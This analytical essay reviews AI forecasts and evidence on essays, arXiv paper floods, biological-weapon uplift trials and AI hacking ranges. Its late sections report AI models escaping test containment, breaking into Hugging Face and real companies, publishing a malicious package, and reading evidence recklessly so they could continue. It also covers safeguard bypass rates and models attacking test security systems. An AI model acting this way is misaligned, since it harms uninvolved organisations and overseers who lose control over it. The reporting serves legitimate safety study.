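Testing the claim in Marche's headline, that the essay is dead, would need a different measure, such as how many essays colleges assign. Even a large fall in that number might not be due to AI, because students were leaving the subjects that assign the most essays long before they could use AI to write them. Marche notes that the number of English majors had nearly halved between the 1990s and 2017, and that history enrolments had dropped 45 percent since 2007.

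Universities' honour codes already banned unauthorised help, but universities had no reliable way to enforce the ban. According to Longreads, some professors now use AI detectors and others have embraced AI, while most educators don't know what to do. Marche gave administrators until the end of 2032, so the last part of the forecast cannot be judged yet.

### Mathematics and the flood of papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. If, as is usually assumed, some problems have no fast exact solution, the result implies that for many problems, such as splitting a network in two to cut as many links as possible, no fast program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods.

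Experts absorbed the proof quickly. Within weeks, Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist in the area, had studied it with the help of GPT-6 Astra and colleagues including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson thinks Moshkovitz probably now understands it as well as anyone, and mentions Moshkovitz's two lectures on it in a single week.

The upheaval in research publishing came before results like this, so they did not cause it. On October 1, a few days before OpenAI released the proof, arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month. arXiv is the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains the limit with three figures, from which the growth rates can be calculated.

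| Month | Papers submitted | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

If submissions to arXiv had kept growing by 10 percent a year, the site would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It actually received over 60 percent more, and that month's submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from the site's staff and volunteer moderators.

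AI tools are clearly part of the cause of the growth in papers. arXiv reports an increase in dense, AI-written papers and in authors splitting one study into several thin articles (Gault, 2026). The best rival explanation is that AI has also become a much more popular subject. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years (Avasthi, 2026), and some of those papers would have been written without AI tools.

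The cap did not stop the growth. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a new record of 42,152 papers in October, 1,789 more than in September. Much of that increase may be due to STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, which received 1,665 papers and required authors to submit each one to arXiv before its November 2 deadline. Many of those authors would have used arXiv anyway, and some may have done so before October, so the conference added fewer than 1,665 papers to the October total. The conference also cannot explain the doubling over two years.

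In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's organisers wrote that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, and thought there might be many more if they did nothing. Even with the new rules, STOC received slightly more than 1,600.

The rules limit each author to five papers, make every submission public under its authors' names, and require a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. For the previous year's conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* only offered authors feedback from an AI tool before they submitted.

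STOC's forecast was good, but the organisers were extending a trend they could already see. Submissions had risen by 50 and 66 percent at two related conferences and tripled, to 60,000, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The closest early forecast is OpenAI's fear in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce spam. That forecast had no date and was not about research. The milestone questions in Katja Grace's surveys did not cover publishing.

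Avasthi objects that the arXiv cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. That is a fair criticism of a permanent limit, but arXiv calls the cap a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, says a small share of authors submit many of the poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time, so other people's work can wait for days or weeks. A per-person limit at least mainly affects the people who submit the most.

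### Effects that needed less than the milestone

In translation and publishing, the effect began before the milestone because users did not need output that good. Google Translate was taking work from translators eight years before Microsoft claimed human parity. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page can tolerate errors, and so can a student who only needs to pass. With preprints, the moderators who have to read a bad paper bear much of the burden. A mathematician with higher standards can check an AI-written proof, which is often easier than finding one.

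People could also start using these tools on their own. A student or researcher needs at most a cheap subscription, and translating a web page or posting a preprint requires no licence. The rewrite of Bun needed only one engineer, and attackers need no one's permission to use AI agents.

Call centres had fewer of these advantages. Like the banks, a company must first fit the software into its own systems, and customers who dislike it can complain or leave. Managers can also reverse the decision, as some did by rehiring staff.

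## Biological weapons thresholds and the evidence on real risk

AI affected translators and research publishers only after many people had used it. A biological attack would need only one person or a small group, and it could kill a very large number of people. Several AI companies therefore decided to prepare for one before anyone could know whether expert-level biology advice from a model would, as forecast, let people without expertise make weapons they could not have made before.

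The feared scenario has four steps: a person with little training decides to cause mass harm, a model gives them the kind of advice an experienced scientist could give, they do the laboratory work successfully, and they carry out an attack that causes the intended harm. Most tests of AI models cover only the second step.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, both to make or obtain such weapons and to use them with potentially catastrophic results. Whether a model does this depends on its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with it than with the tools they already had. A model that has extensive biological knowledge may still provide little uplift, either because its users could have found the same facts online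 or because they cannot put its advice into practice.

### From knowledge tests to precautions

Early studies found that language models gave people little additional help with biological weapons. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of answers slightly at most, and a RAND exercise in which attack plans were about equally viable with and without a language model. These results fitted the simple safety argument that a model could hardly replace experts if it knew less than they did.

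That argument stopped working in early 2025. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In later tests, models had to carry out work as well as answer questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with programming, leading models matched or beat human experts, and one OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA.

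In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the first time it had used them. Its policy required these safeguards if a model reached the capability threshold for biological weapons, or if the company could not establish that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. It later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop biological weapons.

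The evidence at the time was mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies, including a planning trial in which people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. It also lists an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. Eight people are too few to rule out even a large effect, so the ASL-3 decision was a reasonable precaution, but it does not prove that a model had reached the threshold.

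Under ASL-3, separate programs called classifiers check what users type and what Claude replies, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. They are meant to stop long, step-by-step help, so they may let through individual facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

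Other companies soon took similar steps. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for this kind of risk.

Such precautions hinder legitimate biologists, whose questions can look like an attacker's. Anthropic later launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that it could offer the model for other uses while the company worked on more precise filters.

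### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the third step of the chain comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them access to both AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

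The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The group gained access to GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the study ended.

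Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse, but the result was far from what people had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result before they knew it. The table shows their median forecasts and the assumptions the researchers had used to plan the trial.

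| Source of the estimate | Finish all three tasks without AI | Finish all three tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 proven forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, although their median is rough because there were only 17 of them. They greatly overestimated what novices could do even without AI.

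So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent. The result is good evidence against the very large effect some people feared, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

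The secondary results are weak evidence of a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, these comparisons are not independent, and together they are weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would be.

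Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from a description.

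The trial was easier than the real task in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or work with other people. The low success rate in the trial therefore does not directly give the probability that a real attempt would fail.

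### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a job. If so, better models would not help novices much. The other main explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case the trial's result may already be out of date.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for the DNA task. They found that only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which implied a success rate of 21 percent and made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used them.

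The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to 41 percent. Better advice would also have helped with only one of the three tasks. Still, the reanalysis shows that the models' errors caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those errors. The newer models also answer badly worded questions better, which matters for novices.

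Two other groups doubt that a lack of practical skill offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. This one case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but not how often amateurs fail, and making explosives is different from working with living cells.

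More than half of the novices in the trial who worked without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle to each separate task than many people assumed. But hardly anyone, with or without AI, completed the whole sequence of three tasks.

### Evidence since the trial

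Novices gain much more from AI when all the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Ten participants with no scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, while the other 47, who could program, did longer computing tasks. The models alone often did better than the people using them. Similarly, chatbots in the British medical study recognised conditions that their users then failed to name.

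The 4.16 and the 1.42 are consistent because the first measures the second step of the chain and the second measures the third step. The gap between them roughly indicates how much of the benefit is lost between on-screen work and laboratory work. Their ratio is not an exact measure of that loss, because the tasks and participants also differed.

Most of the newer evidence comes from planning exercises. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small trial testing whether its model Beam helped novices plan a biological weapon more than the existing model Kimi K3. Reflection warns in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the study was not statistically significant and included no laboratory work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

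Anthropic had specialists try to plan catastrophic attacks with Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model in September 2026. The biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. According to Anthropic, the model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew the subject caught more of these mistakes, so novices are likely to get less help from the same model, even when it has expert-level knowledge.

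A separate exercise suggests that trained scientists could benefit more. Anthropic's partners asked five biologists, each working with a specialist in using language models, to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell those two biologists' plans from the other three, and one team without a plant disease specialist outscored a team with one on every measure. Five teams are very few, but the result suggests that AI can help trained biologists work well outside their specialty. The threat model behind the threshold concerns people with only basic training, who may not be the first to gain a dangerous ability.

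### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question and still found the results ambiguous.

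Once models pass the quick tests, companies need laboratory trials, which take months, but they usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, after long preparation, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis nearly nine months after that. Quicker analysis would have shortened the delay, but novices need weeks to learn laboratory work, so the trial would still have tested models that were no longer the best available.

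Cost is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of full-time work. In the METR article, one of the trial's senior researchers proposes that an independent team run such trials about twice a year. Companies could then use the results to interpret their quick tests. If novices still failed in the laboratory with one model's help, a new model with a similar benchmark score would probably be no more dangerous.

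This would work only if new models still resemble those in the last trial and the company can strengthen its safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, so a trial that found a danger six months later would come too late.

In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, but it treats its strongest models as if they do. It has also said it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold once the safeguards are in place. Its testing now concentrates on a higher threshold, which is whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists able to design a new weapon. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means nobody may ever establish when, or whether, the first threshold was reached.

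### Why there has been no known attack

No biological attack that depended on AI is publicly known. The simplest explanation is that the models do not yet help enough. The laboratory trial supports this explanation for novices using mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which have more knowledge and make fewer of the errors that hindered participants.

If a lack of hands-on skill is the limit instead, better models will change little. Repeating the trial with newer models would help separate these two explanations, because success should rise only if bad advice was the problem. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected modest progress. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with AI would finish all three tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030.

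There may also be hardly anyone who wants to carry out such an attack. Trials with volunteers cannot test this, but records of misuse offer some evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had stopped biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users were scientists, some with state funding or links to a military institute (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that the cases do not show whether the work was connected to a weapons programme, since the same research can lead to vaccines and treatments.

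None of the five cases fits the feared chain, because the users already had scientific training. The cases are evidence that trained people seek AI help with risky research, but weak evidence about how many novices want to kill on a large scale. They also involved Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no biological misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter biological safeguards.

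Anthropic's safeguards may have stopped some attempts, but the five cases do not prove that the safeguards prevented an attack. After Claude refused one group's request, the group took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. A refusal by one company may therefore only delay a determined user. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that no US government policy requires companies to test their models for such risks.

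The safeguards have also had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without its bioweapon filters. No known disaster resulted, but that is little evidence that the filters are unnecessary, because contractors are unlikely to be planning an attack. Serious attempts that failed because a model refused to help would be better evidence that safeguards work.

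The remaining explanation is that too little time has passed. Models have outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions only since early 2025. Someone who started then would still have had to learn the laboratory work, which could have taken many months, and the public might not hear about a failed attempt. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they call for different policies. Removing safeguards would be dangerous if they have been preventing attacks, and would matter less if few people have the motive, though even one attacker could cause enormous harm.

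### How much a few quiet years can show

Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year, p, and does not depend on what happened the year before. The probability of n years without an attack is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the probability of three years without an incident is 0.98³, or about 94 percent. People who believe the risk is 2 percent should therefore expect no incident in three years, just as people who believe there is no risk would.

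| Yearly chance of an attack | Probability of 3 quiet years | Probability of 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 98% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |

Three quiet years do count against the most alarming forecasts. They hardly help to choose between the lower figures. Imagine someone who thinks that a yearly risk of 2 percent and one of 0.2 percent are equally likely to be correct. After three quiet years, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to

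0.941 / (0.941 + 0.994) ≈ 48.6%

Scientists usually reject a hypothesis when it gives the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, it would take about 148 years without an attack to reject an annual risk of 2 percent or more. Nobody can wait that long, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime. If each new generation makes an attack more likely, attack-free years with older models are even weaker evidence about the next one.

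The forecast about radiologists was much easier to test. Hospitals employ thousands of them, so ten years of hiring figures could show clearly that the predicted fall in jobs had not happened. For biological weapons, the predicted consequence is still undetermined, and the lack of an attack cannot settle it soon. The lack of an attack also doesn't support people who believe the risk is high, since a long quiet period is even more likely if the risk is close to zero.

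Researchers can learn more from the earlier steps in the chain, which they can observe many times. The laboratory trial has already led some forecasters to change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

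If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices finished the core tasks with AI and only 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of such an outbreak would be 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate. That is plausible, because a novice who could do the work would still need the intention and the materials, and because the estimate includes laboratory accidents unrelated to AI.

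## Hacking ability and attacks on real systems

An AI agent can carry out a computer attack by itself, from finding a way in to stealing data, whereas a novice with a good plan for a biological weapon still has months of laboratory work ahead. Evaluators can run almost the whole computer attack on a simulated network without harming anyone. Computer attacks also happen every day, so forecasts about them should be easier to check than forecasts about biological weapons.

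### Forecasts of more and easier attacks

Breaking into well-protected software usually requires finding a vulnerability (a flaw that could let an intruder in) and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw). Few people can do both. If AI could do both unaided, people without those skills might be able to launch attacks on a huge scale.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted more frequent and intense attacks up to 2027. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a June 2026 speech that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

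Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers' work is easier to automate. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal, and a mistake can shut down the system they are protecting, so a person has to approve each step.

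In its annual review, published six weeks later, the NCSC expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can change them. But it warned that they would need investment and clear direction to benefit. The two views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders later.

Chismon's argument also applies less to companies that write software than to those that run it. A developer can check whether a reported flaw is real and whether a fix removes it, so AI can help developers find flaws as efficiently as it helps attackers. Installing the fix is harder for a hospital or a bank that has to keep the affected system running.

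### Two simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they must break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

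Zero Energy, a harder range, took five months to build. It has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no route that its designers left open on purpose. The institute published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

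| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are convincing evidence of a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were 78 percent, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

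The conditions favoured the models, though. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real security team would have had 15 hours in a typical run to notice the intruder. But cost would hardly deter a criminal, since attacking 100 such networks at $168 each would cost less than $17,000.

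Progress had been speeding up before either test. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

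The security company Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### Early access for defenders

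Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, rather than putting it on general sale. It promised them $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. Within a few weeks, Anthropic itself had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

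Anthropic later admitted more organisations, choosing those whose software would cause the most damage if attacked. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Software companies did start fixing flaws much faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. The British government also tried AI on its own networks in a planned four-week pilot, which it extended after seeing the results. The project found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

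These numbers show that developers are finding and fixing more flaws, but not how many remain. They also count published fixes, which protect only the people who install them. The NCSC reports that even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws that already had a fix available. Publishing a fix can increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install it, because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

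### Attacks by criminals and states

Criminals and states have used AI in real attacks. In November 2025, months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack organisations.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several industries since September. Attackers had combined software that security professionals use to test their own defences with cheap open models (which anyone can download) or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using one of these tools, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

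The tools make attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the NCSC found that the tools exploited no new kind of weakness and gave a typical attacker no new capability. They are also easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thinks that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. This is a milder version of the forecast, in which AI helps attackers do more of what they already did.

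"A marked rise" gives no figure, and the NCSC may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Evidence about total attacks is less alarming. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no such rise when the NCSC published its annual review in early November.

Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports an average of 40 attacks a month at the start of 2026, but it cannot show AI's effect without a baseline or a record of which attackers used AI. A count also gives a small intrusion the same weight as one that closes a hospital, so insurance claims or other records of losses would measure the harm better.

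Timing alone makes the 2024 forecast hard to score. The two-year period it covered ended in January 2026, before either AISI milestone and eight months before the rise that the NCSC reported. If that rise was the predicted effect, it came late. But the forecast didn't specify a minimum increase, so even a small rise before January 2026 would have made it correct.

### Tests that broke into real organisations

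In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal information that would help them on the test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Criminals were not behind this or the other best-documented break-ins of that year.

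Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. More outside services were affected than OpenAI first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

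The incident led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even an accident that rare becomes likely when a company runs this many tests.

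A wider search of 481 million records confirmed a fourth case, from January 2026. The models behaved quite differently in the three cases that Anthropic studied closely:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
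- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it realised that they were real.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend), but it had changed its mind by September. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent.

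Google and Meta models also reached real systems during tests in the summer, as did Mythos 5 in a test that AISI ran itself. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access but had not authorised what the model did with that access. AISI described the model's actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

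In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security executive Ross McKerchar argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases are mainly about poor containment. That fits the Anthropic cases well, since properly isolated test machines could not have reached the victims. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because its models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. Better containment also wouldn't make the models less reckless, so they would still be reckless in any job that requires internet access.

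Most forecasts were about outsiders using AI to attack people. In these cases, developers and evaluators caused the harm by accident while testing how dangerous their models were. They had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In the earlier table's terms, this effect was different in kind from the one predicted. It also did not depend on the milestones, since in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, and the January case came three months before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones.

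### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

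On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached this level. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time the company had given it to any model. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. So the company tested the model on 20 more recent flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser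 and a hardened operating system.

Two successes of that kind are weak evidence for "many" systems, and Irregular's results suggest that the model still could not handle the hardest targets. But a model needs to meet only one of the conditions, and AISI said the Zero Energy results supported the rating. OpenAI assigned the rating three months before that evidence came, and its caution now looks justified.

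The rating required stronger safeguards, during development and before release, against malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more requests, and added monitors that can stop it mid-task. It planned to give access to the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first, then to more defenders.

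At least part of the delay came not from the threshold but from the Hugging Face incident, a real accident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the incident. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight would work is

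1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Still, the calculation shows why the company could not rely on refusals alone.

Evidence about Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, as Mythos 5's malicious package did. The two organisations used different scenarios, so both results can be correct, but they suggest that good behaviour in one kind of test is weak evidence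 of how a model will behave in another.

### Prevented or late

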